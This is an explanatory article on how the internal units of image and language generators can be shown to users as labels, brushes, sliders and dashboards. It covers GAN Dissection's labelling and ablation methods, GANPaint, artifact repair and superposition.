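# Exposing the internal units of generative models to users

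## Generative models, their internal units and the people who use them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, sound or text resembling the examples in its training data. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic in successive layers, using constants (the weights) that come from training rather than from a programmer. The program computes very many intermediate numbers as it turns a request into a picture or a paragraph, and it normally discards them once the output is ready.

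People who use generative models rarely see the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. *Hidden Layer Interaction* (Grabe and Zhu, 2023) describes how people who create images with a generator can change its input or rearrange its output but cannot access the layers in between. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about AI systems in general, including chatbots. By 2015 researchers were finding intermediate numbers that correspond to things people recognise, at first mostly in networks that classify images. They later found such numbers in generative models too, for example for a tree in a picture or the sentiment of a sentence. Some researchers have turned these numbers into labels, brushes, sliders and dashboards. Judging such a tool requires some idea of what the numbers are and how they arise,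 which depends on the type of model.

### How a GAN builds a picture

Much of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator scores how real generated images and real photographs look. Training adjusts the generator so that its images score better, and the discriminator so that it distinguishes them from photographs more reliably. After training, engineers keep only the generator.

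*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes every layer of a generator that makes portraits 1,024 pixels square. The generator starts from 512 random numbers, called the latent vector. The first layer converts these into 512 small maps, each a 4-by-4 grid of numbers. The second layer computes 512 new maps, in which each number is a weighted sum over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood in all 512 previous maps. This takes 4,608 weights per new map, and the layer shrinks any negative sum to a fifth of its size. The program then doubles the grid's width and height by copying each number into a 2-by-2 block, and two more layers compute weighted sums at the finer scale. After eight doublings, the maps measure 1,024 by 1,024, and their number has dropped from 512 to 16. The last step blends these 16 maps into three, one each for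 red, green and blue.

Each of those maps is the output of one unit. A unit is one channel of a layer (many authors call it a "neuron"), and its activation is its output for a given input. In an image generator the activation is a map of numbers, and elsewhere it is a single number. This generator has 5,088 units in 18 layers, not counting the final colour step, and training does not give the units names.

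Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Dissection* that the later layers compute the whole picture from the activations of any one layer, so those activations must contain all the information about what the picture shows. This does not settle how they contain it. A handful of units might represent a tree, or the representation might be spread over hundreds of units. If it is spread out, no single unit would be worth showing to anyone.

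### A generator small enough to follow by hand

A hypothetical generator takes a latent vector of two numbers, passes it through one layer of two units, and produces a picture of two pixels, one above the other. Unit A's activation is the first latent number at the upper position and zero at the lower. Unit B's activation is zero at the upper position and the sum of the two latent numbers at the lower. Each pixel's brightness is B's activation at that position plus three times A's.

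| Change | Latent vector | Unit A (upper, lower) | Unit B (upper, lower) | Picture (upper, lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Raise the first latent number by 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (9, 4) |
| Move the latent vector by (1, −1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (9, 3) |
| Force unit A to zero | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

Raising the first latent number brightens both pixels, because both units depend on it. Raising the second would brighten only the lower pixel. To brighten only the upper pixel, a user has to raise the first number and lower the second by the same amount. A combination of changes in fixed proportions, here (1, −1), is called a direction. A slider in a real tool often moves many numbers at once because a direction can have an effect that no single number has. Directions can combine units in the same way.

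The last row of the table leaves the latent vector unchanged and instead overwrites an activation halfway through the computation, which makes the upper pixel go dark.

### Diffusion models

Many text-to-image systems use a diffusion model instead of a GAN. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality images. To train one, a program takes a picture from the training data and mixes it with random noise:

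noisy picture = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of a depends on a step number between 1 and 1,000. At step 1 it is 0.9999 and the picture looks untouched. By step 500 it has fallen to about 0.08, and at step 1,000 it is about 0.00004, so almost nothing of the original remains. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the actual noise.

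To generate an image, the program runs the steps backwards, starting with pure noise at step 1,000. At each step it runs the network to estimate the noise, subtracts a small part of that estimate, rescales the result, adds a little fresh noise, and passes the slightly cleaner picture to the next step. After a thousand steps, or far fewer in later versions, the result is an image that was not in the training set. In a text-to-image system, the prompt is an additional input at every step, and the process usually works on a compressed form of the picture to save computation.

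Ho and colleagues used one network, with the same weights, for every step. Like a GAN, it has layers and units, but a GAN's unit outputs one map per picture, while a diffusion model's unit outputs a new map at each step. Anyone who wants to label or change a diffusion model's unit therefore has to choose the steps as well as the location in the picture.

### Language models

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model first converts each token of the conversation into a long list of numbers. The model's layers then revise every list, one layer after another. Within each layer, attention brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a feedforward network transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a score for every possible next token. The program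 uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The lists are the model's activations. Each token has its own set of values at each layer, but these don't form maps because text has no width and height. Because attention uses information from earlier tokens, an activation computed at the user's first sentence can influence a word hundreds of tokens later. For example, if the activations encode an estimate of the user's age, that estimate can affect the whole conversation without appearing in the text.

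Researchers who study language models work mostly with directions in a model's activations and less with single units. Huang and colleagues cite extensive evidence that directions correspond to concepts and behaviours such as sentiment, truth, political beliefs and refusal of requests. They also note that some concepts do not seem to lie along a straight line, so a tool built on directions will miss or distort them.

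### Reading and controlling

Once a designer has a direction, they can use it to read the model's internal values or to steer the model, which means changing those values to control the output. Suppose a token's activations are (2, 0, 1) and the direction for formal language is (0.6, 0, 0.8). To read, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The interface could show this number on a gauge labelled "formality", and the model would run as before. To steer, the program could add three times the direction to the activations, which makes them (3.8, 0, 3.4), and let the later layers continue from there. The gauge would now show 5. A slider is the obvious interface for steering. For pictures, the counterpart is a brush, which changes units only where the user paints. In the GANpaint demonstration by Bau and colleagues, each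 button, such as "door" or "brick", switches a set of 20 units.

Huang and colleagues further divide control into steering, which means adjustments of varying strength, and editing, which means precise alterations such as switching a unit off or changing a stored weight. The distinction between reading and control matters more to a user, because success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In the example above, the gauge is certain to rise from 2 to 5, but if the later layers don't use that direction, the chatbot writes as it did before. Huang and colleagues give a higher-stakes example of a model that screens job applications. An auditor may be able to read an applicant's gender from the model's activations, but this alone does not establish that gender affected the recommendation. To find that out, someone has to change the value and see whether the recommendation changes.

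Grabe and Zhu discuss a tool that lets users change a generative model without seeing its internal units. Users rearrange objects in a finished picture, and the software rewrites the generator's weights to match. Users get the change they wanted but don't learn what happened inside the generator, so they have little to go on when the next change turns out badly.

### What current products show

Mainstream products give users little access to a model's internal units. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models, and the controls in ChatGPT are prompts, sketches, templates and comments on parts of a picture. Midjourney's *Parameter List* adds settings such as "stylize" and "weird". None of these controls displays an activation. Clarity, a chatbot made by Guide Labs, is an exception. According to *Introducing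 Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), written on the company's behalf, a side panel lists the concepts behind each chunk of the answer, and a button amplifies or suppresses them. Clarity is so far available only by invitation.

Some features of ordinary chatbots resemble gauges and sliders but do not show users the model's internal units. ChatGPT has a "warmth" menu with the choices More, Default and Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* presents it as a response style that works alongside the user's written instructions, and the user sees no internal quantity before or after choosing. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can show a section headed "Thinking" above its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes this text as a summary, written by a different model, of reasoning that Claude produced in words. Even the unsummarised reasoning would be generated text and would not show the activations behind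 it.

A commercial model runs on its provider's computers, so only the provider can read or change its activations. Researchers and hobbyists who want to study a model's internals mostly use models whose weights anyone can download.

### Three audiences

Researchers, including the auditors who check models for safety or bias, want as much access as possible. Huang and colleagues describe tools for this group that expose raw weights, activations and the connections between layers, and that let users change a value and see the effect. These researchers have hypotheses to test and the training to doubt the results. They can tolerate a cluttered screen but not a wrong label, because their next experiment may rely on that label.

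Grabe and Zhu imagine a tool for artists and designers in which the user "pulls up" a layer, sees pictures of what its units respond to, and strengthens or weakens each one. Early and late layers would change different aspects of the image, from edges and textures to whole objects, and in time the user would get a feel for how the generator puts an image together. The proposal is a design fiction. Grabe and Zhu did not build the tool, so they offer no evidence that artists would learn this or want to. The proposal does show that artists and designers, who want to make something, would judge such a tool by a different standard from researchers. A slider with a misleading name can still be useful to them if its effect is interesting and repeatable.

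The general public mostly uses chatbots for advice, company or help with a task, and has no prior interest in their layers. Huang and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that lay users would generally rather see how confident a model is and what context lies behind its answer than understand its internals. In their example, someone asking for relationship advice may want to see which of the personal details they mentioned pushed the answer in a particular direction. A label shown to such users has to be correct and hard to misread, because they cannot check it. Wording alone can mislead them, because a display of what the model "believes" or "wants" invites people to treat a statistical pattern as an intention.

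Few designers have built interfaces for this last group. Huang and colleagues classify eleven existing interfaces and count three as meant for lay users. All three are dashboards for chatbots, and only one lets its user change anything. The scheme has no separate category for artists, and it places GANpaint outside the lay group, although GANpaint takes no more skill to use than a child's drawing program.

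## How a unit in an image generator is matched to an object and tested

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used two procedures to test whether a generator represents an object such as a tree with a few units or many. Dissection finds units whose activation maps line up with an object in the generated images and labels them. Intervention forces units on or off and measures whether the object appears or disappears.

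The generators were Progressive GANs, which Karras and colleagues designed. Each one made 256-by-256-pixel pictures of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. Most of the experiments concern the fourth layer, where each of the 512 units outputs an 8-by-8 grid of numbers.

### Giving a unit a name

The labelling method comes from earlier work on networks that classify photographs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran classifiers on pictures labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with about 1,200 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to whole objects. They named each unit after the concept that best matched the regions where the unit was most active. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters judged whether the automatic labels described the units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic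 labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, partly because the concept list had few good words for simple visual patterns.

A generator makes new pictures, so nobody has outlined the objects in them. Bau and colleagues therefore replaced the human outlines with a segmentation network, a separate program that marks which pixels in a picture belong to which object. Their network had learned from hand-labelled photographs of scenes and could mark 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split every object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that a unit for the lower half of a chair could get a label too.

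To compare one unit with one class of object, the program does the following:

1. The generator makes a picture from a random latent vector, and the program saves the unit's 8-by-8 map.
2. The program enlarges the map to the size of the picture, so that each of the 64 numbers accounts for a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels.
3. It keeps only the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. These form the unit's region.
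4. The segmentation network marks the pixels of the finished picture that show the object.
5. The program repeats this for many pictures and measures how well the two sets of pixels overlap.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

It runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. The program adds up the counts over all pictures before dividing.

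Suppose a dining room generator makes two pictures of 100 pixels each. In the first, the segmentation network marks 30 pixels as table. The unit's region covers 26 pixels, 20 of them on the table, so the two regions together cover 36 pixels. The second picture has no table, but the unit's region covers 4 pixels of floor. Over both pictures, the regions share 20 pixels and together cover 40, so the IoU is 20/40, or 0.5.

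Counting the pixels on which the unit and the segmentation network agree would be far too generous a measure, because most pixels are not table. The two agree on 180 of the 200 pixels here, or 90%, but a unit that was never active would agree on 170, or 85%, even though its IoU would be zero.

The result also depends on where the threshold lies. The table below continues the example, with the middle row showing the case just described.

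| Threshold | Pixels in the unit's region | Of these, on a table | Pixels in either region | IoU | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 28 | 92 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| High | 8 | 8 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

A low threshold includes nearly all of the table but also a lot of floor, and raising it enough to exclude the floor leaves very little of the table. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest information quality ratio, shown in the last column. This ratio measures how closely two properties of a pixel are related: whether it is in the unit's region and whether it is on a table. It is the mutual information of the two (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) divided by their joint entropy (the total uncertainty about both). The ratio is 0 if the properties are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.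 The program finds a separate threshold for every pairing of a unit with a class, using different pictures from those used to compute the scores. It then labels each unit with the class that has the highest IoU.

### Which units got names

One unit in the third layer of the dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the two regions were equally large, about half of each would lie inside the other. Even an ideal unit would fall well short of 1, because an 8-by-8 map cannot follow the outline of a table leg. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, angle and clutter. Bau and colleagues noted that being a table was the only obvious thing the regions had in common, which suggests that the unit stands for something more abstract than a particular pattern of pixels.

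The table unit's layer had 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables, and the fourth layer of the living room generator had 65 units, out of 512, that matched sofas. So the best-known examples of single units with clear meanings come from layers where dozens of other units have the same label. The threshold for a match was also low. When comparing generators, Bau and colleagues counted a unit if its IoU was above 0.05 and it agreed with the segmentation network on more than 75% of pixels. Two regions of equal size reach an IoU of 0.05 when they share about a tenth of their area.

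The units that matched objects were mainly in the middle layers of the network. In the first layer of a generator of living room images, only two units matched anything closely, and both tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A designer would therefore look in the middle layers for units to use in a brush that adds furniture, and near the end of the network for units that change colours.

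The objects that units matched also depended on the kind of scene the generator made. Kitchen generators had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, while a conference room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. More units matched objects as training went on, and such units were more common in better versions of the generator. For example, letting the discriminator compare the pictures in a batch during training raised the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%.

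Bau and colleagues checked the labels for one layer against human judgement. For each of 512 units in a living room generator, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the pictures in which the unit was most active and described the highlighted areas in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half the workers gave the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these, using exactly the workers' word for 104 and usually a slightly broader or narrower one for the rest. In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels.

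The five rejected labels show a problem for interface designers. People who had seen only one unit's top 20 pictures thought it was a sofa unit, but the program had checked 1,000 pictures and found that the unit was more often active on ceilings. A tool that explains a unit by showing its most extreme examples, a natural design choice, would mislead users in the same way.

For another 47 units, the workers agreed on a word but the program had no confident label. One of these units was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation network had no class. For 311 units, or 61% of the layer, the workers did not agree on a word.

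The segmentation network could also mislabel distorted pictures. As a result, an older type of GAN, trained on bedrooms, appeared to have units for sky, ground and buildings. These labels disappeared when Bau and colleagues left out the units that were most active in unrealistic pictures.

The labelling method does not require a unit to be a single channel. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a later framework for checking labels, uses "unit" to mean any single number computed from a network's input, including the projection of the network's activations onto a direction.

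### Forcing units off and on

A label shows only that a unit's activity correlates with an object. A unit can be active wherever there is a tree and still contribute nothing to drawing it. To test whether a set of units causes an object to appear, Bau and colleagues overwrote the units' activations while the generator was running and let the later layers finish the picture. Ablation sets the chosen units to zero. Insertion sets each unit to a fixed high value, its average activation at places where the object is present. Either can apply to the whole map or only to certain positions, and all other activations in that layer stay the same.

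If the units cause trees, there should be more tree after insertion than after ablation. The average causal effect measures the difference:

average causal effect = (tree pixels after insertion − tree pixels after ablation) ÷ tree pixels normally present

The segmentation network counts the pixels, and the program averages the counts over many pictures and positions. Dividing by the normal amount allows common objects to be compared with rare ones.

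In an invented church generator, trees normally cover 20 of every 100 pixels, and three units have maps that match trees.

| Units forced | Tree pixels after insertion | Tree pixels after ablation | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 16 | 0.4 |
| B | 22 | 18 | 0.2 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A and B together | 50 | 4 | 2.3 |

Unit C might have the best IoU of the three, but the later layers don't use it to generate trees. A and B together have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, because each can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Testing units one at a time would miss this. Bau and colleagues found that objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so they needed a way to choose sets of units.

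Trying every set of units is impossible, since there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. The method instead makes the choice gradual by giving each unit a number α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α, and partial insertion moves the activation a fraction α of the way towards the fixed high value. For a unit with an activation of 2, a high value of 10 and an α of 0.25, ablation gives 1.5 and insertion gives 4.

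The program then adjusts all 512 values of α in small steps to minimise

−(average causal effect) + λ × √(sum of all α²)

The first term favors a large effect on the object, the second penalizes using units that contribute little, and the constant λ balances the two. The search starts from the labels, with α = 1 for the unit with the highest IoU and proportionally lower values for the others. For rare objects such as doors, most positions in a picture are useless for the search, so the program concentrates on places that have a door and places where one would appear if every unit in the layer were forced to its high value. When the search ends, the program keeps the units with the largest α. In the church generator, ablating units chosen this way removed more trees than ablating the same number chosen by IoU alone.

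The same segmentation network supplies the labels, guides the search and measures the outcome. If an ablation left a mangled table that the network no longer detected, the table would count as removed. The paper's examples suggest that this was not the usual result, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

### Objects that would not go away

For each of five kinds of object in conference rooms, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units and measured how many of the object's pixels disappeared across 1,000 pictures. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared entirely.

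Whether an object could be removed also depended on the scene. Windows largely disappeared from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference tables. In some scenes the generator replaced them with something similar, such as a painting. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator learned how optional each object is in a given type of room. A conference room needs chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the training pictures would have included few examples of either room without them.

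That is a reasonable guess, but the tables may also have remained because they depend on more units than were ablated. Bau and colleagues always ablated 20 units so that they could compare objects and generators equally. An object that depends on 60 units would still appear after 20 were ablated, whether or not the generator had learned to treat it as compulsory. Such numbers are possible, at least by the loose standard for a match, since the living room generator has 65 sofa units. Distinguishing the two explanations would require ablating more and more units to see whether the tables eventually disappeared while the rest of the room stayed intact.

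Insertion gave a more striking result. Bau and colleagues took 20 units that cause doors in church pictures and forced them on at one position of the 8-by-8 map at a time. Although the units were set to the same values each time, the doors varied in size, angle, material and style to suit the building. At most positions no door appeared. Insertion worked especially well at windows and on brick walls, but produced nothing in the sky or on trees. Some of the successes were less impressive than they sound, because enlarging an existing door also added door pixels.

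The later layers evidently combine the door signal with information about its surroundings. To see where the signal was lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed after an insertion. The change grew with each layer up to layer 12, and the change that reached layer 14 was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the network suppresses the unwanted doors. For a user, the same control at the same setting therefore works in one part of the picture but has no effect in another.

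### Ablating the units behind faulty pictures

Progressive GANs sometimes make pictures with obvious faults, called artifacts, such as smeared patches or impossible textures. For each unit in the fourth layer, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, in which that unit was most active. They flagged 20 units whose pictures had noticeable artifacts, which took a person about ten minutes, and then ablated all 20.

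Bau and colleagues measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses an image-recognition network to compare the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower distances are better, and they reported that turning off the flagged units reduced the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the edited pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time when the flagged units were off, and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when random units were off.

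Bau and colleagues measured the distance on 10,000 pictures in which the flagged units were highly active, and which were therefore most likely to have the fault, rather than on a random sample of the generator's output. The drop from 43.16 to 27.14 shows that the repair works where it is needed, but not how much it improves an average picture. Many pictures may barely change, because setting a unit to zero does little if it was already close to zero. These numbers also cannot support the paper's remark that the repaired network beats the best GANs of the time, because that would require a comparison on ordinary samples.

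Selecting pictures in which the flagged units were strongly active also makes the random ablation a weaker control than it seems. The random units may not have been active in those pictures, so switching them off may have had little effect. A stricter control would have used units that were equally active in the same pictures but had no visible connection to the fault.

The size of the effect varied between reports. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the paper, gave a drop from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and a human preference of 79.0%. It did not explain why its figures differ from those in the full paper. The relative drop is similar in the two versions, at 37% and 39%, so the exact values probably matter less than the pattern.

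The researchers also tried to find the faulty units automatically. For each unit, a program selected the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 in which the unit was most active and computed their distance from real photographs. Of the 20 units with the largest distances, 10 had also been flagged by hand. Ablating the automatically chosen 20 brought the distance to 27.6, almost as good as the manual choice, and ablating all 30 units from both lists brought it to 26.1. There is no single correct set of artifact units, since ablating either list gave nearly the same improvement even though the lists share only half their units.

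In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found several limits to this kind of repair. They labelled generated pictures by hand and judged that 17% of churches, 39% of faces and 41% of bedrooms had artifacts. One unit in the church generator had the fifth-worst automatic score out of 512 units, although the pictures that activated it looked natural.

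Tousi and colleagues then built their own method, which also uses IoU. They trained a classifier to tell flawed pictures from good ones, used a heat map to find the part of the picture that led the classifier to detect a flaw, and selected the units whose maps overlapped most with that part. Ablating the top 20 units did little harm to good pictures and removed some faults, such as a shadow that the older method had missed. But neither method could repair a hole in a church wall or one kind of faulty texture. Ablating 15 units picked by hand did fix the texture, which suggests that the top 20 didn't include all the units responsible for it.

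Ablating more units slowly shrank a stain in one picture but made the trees and the church worse. Some of the units had no single clear meaning, and switching off a unit that takes part in several concepts removes its contribution to all of them. One proposed cause of such mixed units is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units. Tousi and colleagues got better results by weakening units across several early layers instead of setting them to zero in one. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) describes another approach, which uses the generator's own internal properties to detect and correct artifacts, without human labels or a second network.

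### GANPaint

Bau and colleagues built GANPaint, the drawing program whose buttons each control a set of 20 units, from the church generator. When the user picks a button and draws on the picture, the program turns those units on at the positions under the brush. The eraser sets them to zero. The generator then recomputes the picture from the units' layer onwards, and the later layers determine how the new door or tree looks.

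The brush is coarse because the map has only 64 positions. Bau and colleagues also warn on their project page that GANPaint does not always do what the user wants, since objects appear only where the generator can fit them in. Someone curious about the model learns something when a door won't appear in the sky, but to someone who just wants to draw one there, the button seems broken. Nothing on the screen shows that a later layer has cancelled the change.

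The first version worked only on pictures that the generator had made itself. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, extended it to photographs that users upload. The program first searches for activations from which the generator produces something close to the photograph. It then edits them at the painted positions:

new activation = strength × the object's average activation

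Each edit applies only to the units that belong to the chosen object, and everything else stays the same. The user can set the strength to low, medium or high, and a strength of zero erases the object. A panel beside the picture lists the edits so far, and the user can remove any of them.

A generator can't reproduce most real photographs exactly. The church generator, for example, left out people and vehicles. Bau and colleagues adapted the later layers to each photograph so that everything outside the painted area matched the original. They left the early layers unchanged so the buttons kept their meanings. The adaptation took up to 30 seconds per edit, and users saw a rougher preview in the meantime.

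206 online workers compared pairs of edited photographs and chose the one with the more realistic insertion. When the choice was between the generator's output with and without the adaptation, 37.4% preferred the version without it. When the choice was between the adapted output and the best conventional method for blending a new object into a photograph, 47.2% preferred the conventional result, so the adapted generator had a slight advantage. The workers judged finished pictures and did not use the editor, so the study does not show whether people could make the changes they wanted or learn anything about the generator.

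The editor also had trouble removing furniture. When a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. Bau and colleagues attributed this to poor disentanglement, meaning that the activations for chairs also affect other things in the scene.

### What the 2020 study changed

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, combined the work on classifiers and generators and simplified the method. Bau, Zhu and colleagues defined a unit's region as the positions where its activation was in its top 1%, whatever the class, instead of searching for a separate threshold for every unit and class. They then ranked units by IoU and took the top 20, instead of optimising α.

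The new threshold makes IoU scores lower and harder to compare with the earlier ones. A unit's region now covers only 1% of all positions, so a class that covers 5% of them can reach an IoU of at most 20%, even if every position in the region is correct. This helps explain why the study accepts matches with an IoU as low as 4%. The study also reports that the segmentation network's average IoU against human labels is only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit's score reflects the network's mistakes as well as the unit's.

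In a kitchen generator, the fifth layer had the most varied units for objects and parts. Of its 512 units, 19 matched whole objects, 41 matched parts of objects, one matched a material and six matched colours. The other 445 did not match anything on the list well enough to count.

Bau and colleagues also ran an intervention test on a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Ablating the four units most important for recognising ski resorts, which were active on snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy for that scene from 81.4% to 64.0%. Ablating the top 20 cut it to 53.5% (guessing would give 50%), while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. When they ablated the other 492 units in the layer instead, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. Across the 365 scenes, accuracy for each scene similarly depended mostly on a small set of units, and the units that mattered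 to many scenes tended to be the ones that best matched a human concept.

Ablating the 20 generator units that best matched trees removed only 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 church pictures. Where trees did vanish, walls and windows appeared in their place. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator computes the parts of a building that a tree will hide. But the later layers could also have generated a plausible wall once the tree signal was gone, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

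The researchers also repeated the door test at every position in 10,000 pictures. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost impossible to add to trees or sky. The finding that the same units work in some places but not in others is therefore based on many pictures rather than a few hand-picked examples.

Bau and colleagues also tested how reliably a single well-labelled unit indicates its object. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Using only this unit's peak activation, they tried to separate 800 pictures with large windows from 800 without, and were right 78.2% of the time. The failures included kitchens with large windows in which unit 314 was not active at all, presumably because other units had produced the window. A display that showed the word "window" only when unit 314 was active would have missed those windows,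 even though the unit's label is correct.

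## Why units and human concepts often fail to match

In Bau and colleagues' kitchen generator, most units matched no concept on the list closely enough to be named, even in the most varied layer. A unit can go unnamed because the list has no word for what it does, because the network spreads its concepts over many units, or because training did not reward units for matching human concepts. People can also misunderstand a correctly named unit. These problems need different remedies. For example, a longer list cannot separate two concepts that share a unit.

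Much of the evidence comes from networks that classify or encode photographs, because researchers can show such a network any picture. Applying this evidence to generators often takes some guesswork.

### The list of concepts

Network Dissection can only give a unit a name from its list, which has 584 objects but just 47 textures and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responds to anything else will score badly, however clear its behaviour is to a person. Sometimes the program picks a name that is too narrow. It labelled one unit in AlexNet "crosswalk", while people described the unit as responding to horizontal lines.

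The program also keeps only the best label for each unit, even if the unit matches several. Suppose a unit's region covers 100 pixels, of which 40 show wheels, 30 show clock faces and 30 show plates, and the pictures contain 60 wheel pixels in all. The IoU for wheels is 40/120, or 0.33, almost the same as for the table unit in the dining room generator. The program names the unit "wheel", although most of its region shows something else, because the list of labels doesn't include a better name such as "round thing".

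Bau and colleagues found that changing the IoU threshold for a match changed how many units got names but left the ranking of networks much the same. This is a good reason to trust the method for comparing networks, but it is less useful to someone pressing a button, who depends on one particular label.

A newer approach does without the list and has a language model write the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on how researchers score such labels, describes the usual procedure. One model proposes a description from examples of a unit's activity, and a prediction task then tests the description. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this to pictures:

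1. A captioning model describes each patch of an image separately.
2. A language model sees the captions and activations for five images with high activity and guesses what they have in common.
3. A language model receives that guess, along with captions from five other highly active images and five random ones, and predicts the activation of every patch.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

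Researchers applied the method to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A user study supported using the score to measure how understandable a feature is. The standard measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality, such as how few features it uses at once, did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a designer cannot assume that a sparser dictionary will have clearer labels.

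*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined public evaluation data for language models and found that structural shortcuts in the data can inflate the scores given to written labels. When this happens, a high score is weak evidence that the label is right.

### More concepts than units

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit in a language model that responds to city names, date formats and computer code.

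One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks. Each concept has its own direction in the activations, and the directions overlap.

A hypothetical layer has two units, A and B, and has to store three concepts. The activations are (0.87, 0.5) for a tree, (−0.87, 0.5) for a dome and (0, −1) for a door. On a graph, these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. When a picture contains several of the objects, their activations add up. To measure each concept, the next layer multiplies the combined activations by that concept's values, entry by entry, adds the products, and replaces any negative total with zero.

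| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Tree reading | Dome reading | Door reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dome | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree and dome | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tree, dome and door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, with unit A forced to zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With one object in the picture, the next layer reads all three concepts perfectly from two units. With two objects, the readings are correct but weaker, and with all three, they cancel out completely.

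The units themselves are poor labels for concepts. Unit B is equally active for trees and domes, and unit A is at zero when a picture contains both. Someone who switched off A, thinking it was the tree unit, would weaken the tree and create a faint dome. Something similar may have happened when Tousi and colleagues ablated units to remove a stain and also damaged the trees and the church.

Superposition works best for rare concepts. If each of the three objects appears independently in one picture in ten, about 90% of the pictures with any of them contain only one. If each appears in half of all pictures, more than half of the pictures with any of them contain at least two. Larger layers also have less interference. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that a space with many dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Multiplying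 two of the directions above entry by entry and adding the products gives −0.5. For two random directions of length 1 in a layer of 512 units, the same calculation typically gives a result about 0.04 above or below zero.

The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* developed both clean and polysemantic units, as real networks do. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic units in its later layers. The theory predicts this because later layers deal with rarer concepts, such as floppy ears rather than edges. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition as likely in large networks, but the neat geometry, such as evenly spaced arrows, as much less certain.

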